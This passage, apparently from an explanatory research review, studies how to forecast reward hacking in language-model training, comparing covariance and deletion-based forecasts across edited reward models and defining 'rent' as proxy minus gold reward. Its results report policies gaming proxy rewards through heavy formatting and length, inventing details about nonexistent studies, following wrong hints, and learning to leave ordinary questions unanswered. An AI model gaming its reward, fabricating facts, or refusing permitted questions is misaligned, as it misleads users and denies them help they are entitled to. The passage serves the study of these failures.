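Replacing f with the true reward t gives a test for harm, because slightly more optimization helps only while the covariance of true and proxy reward is positive. In the three-answer example, a good answer has a true reward of 1 and an exploit has a true reward of −1. The covariance is therefore the frequency of good answers times their score gap, minus the frequency of exploits times their score gap.

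| Policy | Good answers: frequency × gap | Exploits: frequency × gap | Covariance of true and proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | +0.090 | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.099 |
| β = 1 | +0.165 | +0.046 | +0.119 | 0.211 |
| β = 2/3 | +0.156 | +0.157 | 0.00 | 0.249 |
| β = 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.404 | −0.39 | 0.164 |
| β = 0.25 | −0.062 | +0.077 | −0.14 | −0.930 |

The test correctly predicts that training will raise true reward at first. The covariance reaches zero where true reward peaks and is negative after that. But its starting value does not show when this will happen. Extrapolating from that value to β = 0.25 (1/β = 4) would predict that true reward rises by 0.35, but it falls by 1.03.

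*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward, as optimization gets stronger, either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Without such conditions, it can change direction repeatedly. This can happen if answers alternate between good and bad groups as proxy scores rise, and each group is much rarer than the one before, because each group can then dominate in turn as optimization gets stronger.

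The starting samples may also show no sign of the problem that appears later, such as the blocked on-ramps in the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues.

### Eight edited reward models and a placebo

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used models from an earlier paper by the same group (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The policy and the proxy reward model were both built on Qwen3-1.7B, and the proxy was trained on 3,000 comparisons. The gold reward was the average score of two public reward models, based on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two judge models from another family, Gemma 4, agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of 444 test pairs.

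The experiment began with six policies that had already trained against the proxy for 600 steps. Their answers were heavily formatted, with an average of about 32 headers, bold phrases and list markers.

The researchers then retrained copies of the proxy to give higher or lower scores to four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. Each training pair contained an answer and the same answer without the feature, and the researchers raised or lowered the target probability that the original was better. The eight edited models had different combinations of these changes.

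A ninth copy served as a placebo. It trained on the same 5,997 pairs, but its target probabilities reproduced the original proxy's score differences. Comparing the edited models with the placebo therefore removed any effect of retraining itself.

The researchers trained each of the six policies for 50 steps against the placebo, then started nine 200-step RLOO runs from each resulting policy, one for each reward model. Before these runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models and computed the covariances.

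The researchers compared the covariance forecast with a more intuitive one based on deletion. A feature's deletion effect is the average drop in an answer's score when they delete that feature and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The deletion forecast multiplies the change in each feature's deletion effect by the covariances among the features. The two forecasts agree only if the change in score is a simple sum over the listed features.

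### What the forecasts got right

Under two of the eight edits, answers grew longer until 48% of them reached the length limit under one edit and 30% under the other. A rule set in advance excluded both edits from the main analysis. Pairing each of the other six edits with each of four features gives 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 forecasts had the right direction at steps 160 to 200.

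The price forecast also got the direction of all 20 changes right. Direction was not very hard to predict, since headers and list markers always moved the way the researchers had edited their scores. The two methods differed in how well they predicted the size of the changes. The table shows how much of the squared change each forecast explained, with one value of κ per feature fitted to the results.

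| Feature | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Most of the difference came from length, whose effect on reward can't be measured by deletion because shortening an answer also removes content. Reward models edited to favor headers also gave higher scores to the longer answers that contained them, and the covariance includes this effect. Under two edits to the reward model, answers became longer although the deletion-based forecast had predicted shorter ones.

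The effects of formatting features on the proxy's score are also not additive. On the starting policies' answers, deleting headers and bold text lowered the original proxy's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

The result also held in a repeat on three starting policies that used GRPO instead of RLOO. The covariance forecast predicted all 22 stable directions correctly and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for prices. For this forecast, the researchers divided rewards by their spread, as GRPO does.

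Predicting the absolute size of a change requires estimating κ from a past run. The fitted values were between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that the full exponential tilt would give at β = 0.005. In another set of runs, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0025 raised the eventual change in formatting from 3.9 to 7.4 elements per answer, whereas the full tilt would imply a fourfold increase. Training settled before it reached the full-tilt optimum, perhaps because finite steps or limits on each update also hold the policy back.

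### Switching to a new reward model

The edited reward models are artificial, so the researchers also tested the forecast on a more ordinary change. They started from three of the policies and replaced the original proxy with a Qwen model trained on 20,000 comparisons, a Qwen model trained on 80,000, or a Llama model trained on 20,000. They kept the values of κ from the earlier runs, so the test was out-of-sample.

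The forecast predicted all seven stable directions correctly and explained 66% of the change after 200 steps. It was least accurate for headers under the Llama model, where headers increased by about 3.5 times the predicted amount. When the researchers repeated the test with all six starting policies, the forecast explained 74%.

Formatting and length increased with all three new reward models, but so did gold reward. A forecast of longer answers therefore does not by itself predict harm.

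### Forecasting the gap between proxy and gold reward

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* defines *rent* as proxy reward minus gold reward, borrowing the economics term for income that a firm gets by exploiting the rules without producing anything of value. Both rewards are standardized and gold reward stands in for true reward, so a policy's average rent is its on-policy error. After 600 steps of training a Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, 41% of the proxy gain was rent. Gold reward had leveled off but had not collapsed.

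Using rent or gold reward as the feature f gives a forecast of how an edit to the proxy will affect that quantity. Rent is always computed with the original proxy, even when the policy trained against an edited one. Over steps 20 to 30, the rank correlation between forecast and result across the six edits was 0.94 for rent and 0.89 for gold reward. Individual forecasts were less reliable. Of those clearly different from zero, 20 of 23 for rent and 19 of 25 for gold reward had the right sign.

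By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had reversed, with a correlation of −0.77 for rent. The table lists the edits from best to worst forecast. Changes are in standard deviations relative to the placebo. The covariances are not scaled by κ, so only their order and sign matter.

| Edit to the scores of headers, lists and summaries | Covariance with rent | Rent, steps 20–30 | Rent, steps 160–200 | Gold reward, steps 160–200 |
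|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers down, lists up, summaries down | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 | −0.220 |
| All three down | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 | −0.118 |
| Headers up, lists up, summaries down | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 | −0.184 |
| All three up | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| Headers up, lists down, summaries down | +0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 | −0.104 |
| Headers up, lists down, summaries up | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.064 |

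The edit with the best forecast did the most damage. The early differences that the forecast ranked correctly were at most 0.03 standard deviations, while the later ones reached 0.23. A 30-step trial run would have misled a developer in the same way.

Six edits are a small sample, but for every starting policy the correlation was positive early and negative late. The edited models' scores also differed in spread, which acts as a step size under RLOO. Equalizing the spread at the start did not prevent the reversal (1.00 early, −0.60 late), and neither did using GRPO (0.89 early, −0.83 late).

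The forecast was that rent would fall and gold reward would rise under all three replacement reward models, most under the Qwen model with 80,000 comparisons and least under the Llama model. This was still true at step 200, when gold reward had risen by 0.27 standard deviations under that Qwen model and 0.07 under the Llama model. The correct order could be luck, since three models have only six possible orders. The predicted directions of change are stronger evidence, because they were right for all six starting policies. Accuracy would not have predicted the gain from the Llama model, because that model and the original proxy were both about 80% accurate on held-out pairs.

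The researchers also applied the forecast to 13 earlier countermeasures whose results they already knew. These included length penalties and random audits, which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on some answers and penalized the policy for excessive rent. At step 100, the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the change in rent but only 0.40 with the change in gold reward. Most of these countermeasures directly reduce the incentive to raise proxy reward, which makes a fall in rent easier to predict than an improvement in the answers.

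### Distance travelled

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rent forecast fails once the policy moves too far from where they took the samples. In the three sets of runs with edited reward models, the late rise in rent had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.89 with the policy's extra KL divergence from its starting point, relative to the placebo. The policy moved furthest under the two edits in the table that lowered the scores of headers. For the edit with the best forecast, the extra divergence was about 0.09 nats per token, or roughly 45 nats over a 500-token answer. The policies also removed two to three times as many headers as predicted. None of the three replacement reward models lowered the scores of headers, which may be why their order held.

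The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so they tested it in 27 new runs. One reward model raised the scores of headers and list markers, and another lowered them by the same amount. The policy again moved further after the cut, in all nine combinations of starting policy and β. But gold reward did not consistently fall further after the cut, and its correlation with the extra distance was only −0.35. Distance may therefore indicate that the forecast is out of date without causing the harm.

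### Recomputing the covariance during training

The obvious remedy is to sample the policy again partway through training. In the 27-run experiment, the researchers resampled at step 400 for two of the three values of β, then recomputed the covariance between formatting and the change in reward.

With the reward model that favored formatting, the covariance fell to 0.68 of its starting value at β = 0.02, about the same as under the placebo. With the reward model that penalized formatting, the covariance doubled at β = 0.02, so the incentive to remove formatting grew stronger. At β = 0.005, that covariance changed sign for all three starting policies. The policies were now writing longer answers, and on those answers, for reasons the researchers don't know, the reward model edited to penalize formatting favored formatting more than the placebo did.

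Recomputing also helps with rare exploits. In the three-answer example, 3,200 samples from the reference policy would contain about three exploits, and missing them would raise the estimated covariance only from 0.087 to 0.090. At β = 1, the same number of samples would contain about 54 exploits. A developer who kept sampling would see the covariance fall to zero near β = 2/3 and could stop optimizing there.

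*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a case where the starting score gap was misleading. The researchers asked policies about nonexistent studies, laws and companies. Before training, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of its answers. The Qwen proxy scored such answers higher than honest uncertainty, and training against it raised the rate to 97%. A Llama proxy scored the two kinds of answer equally, which suggests no change, but training against it cut the rate to 17%. The policy had learned to avoid answering, and it also left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%. On the trained policy's answers, the Llama proxy scored inventions about half a standard deviation lower. The training did not include these questions, so the policy may have learned to avoid answering from other prompts.

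### Small models, visible features and automated judges

The evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a few related reward models. The edited features are also unusually easy to work with because simple rules can count and delete them. Forecasting sycophancy or deception would require a reliable way to label each answer.

Getting a true reward for the 3,200 answers from each starting policy took little effort with the gold models. Human ratings would be slower to collect and noisier. The covariances with gold reward were at most about 0.01 for the six edits, so the noise could easily obscure their sign.

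Chance during training also limits these forecasts. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, when the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs ended with the model following almost every wrong hint, but the third did not. All three started from the same model with the same reward, so no single forecast from the starting samples could have been right for all of them.
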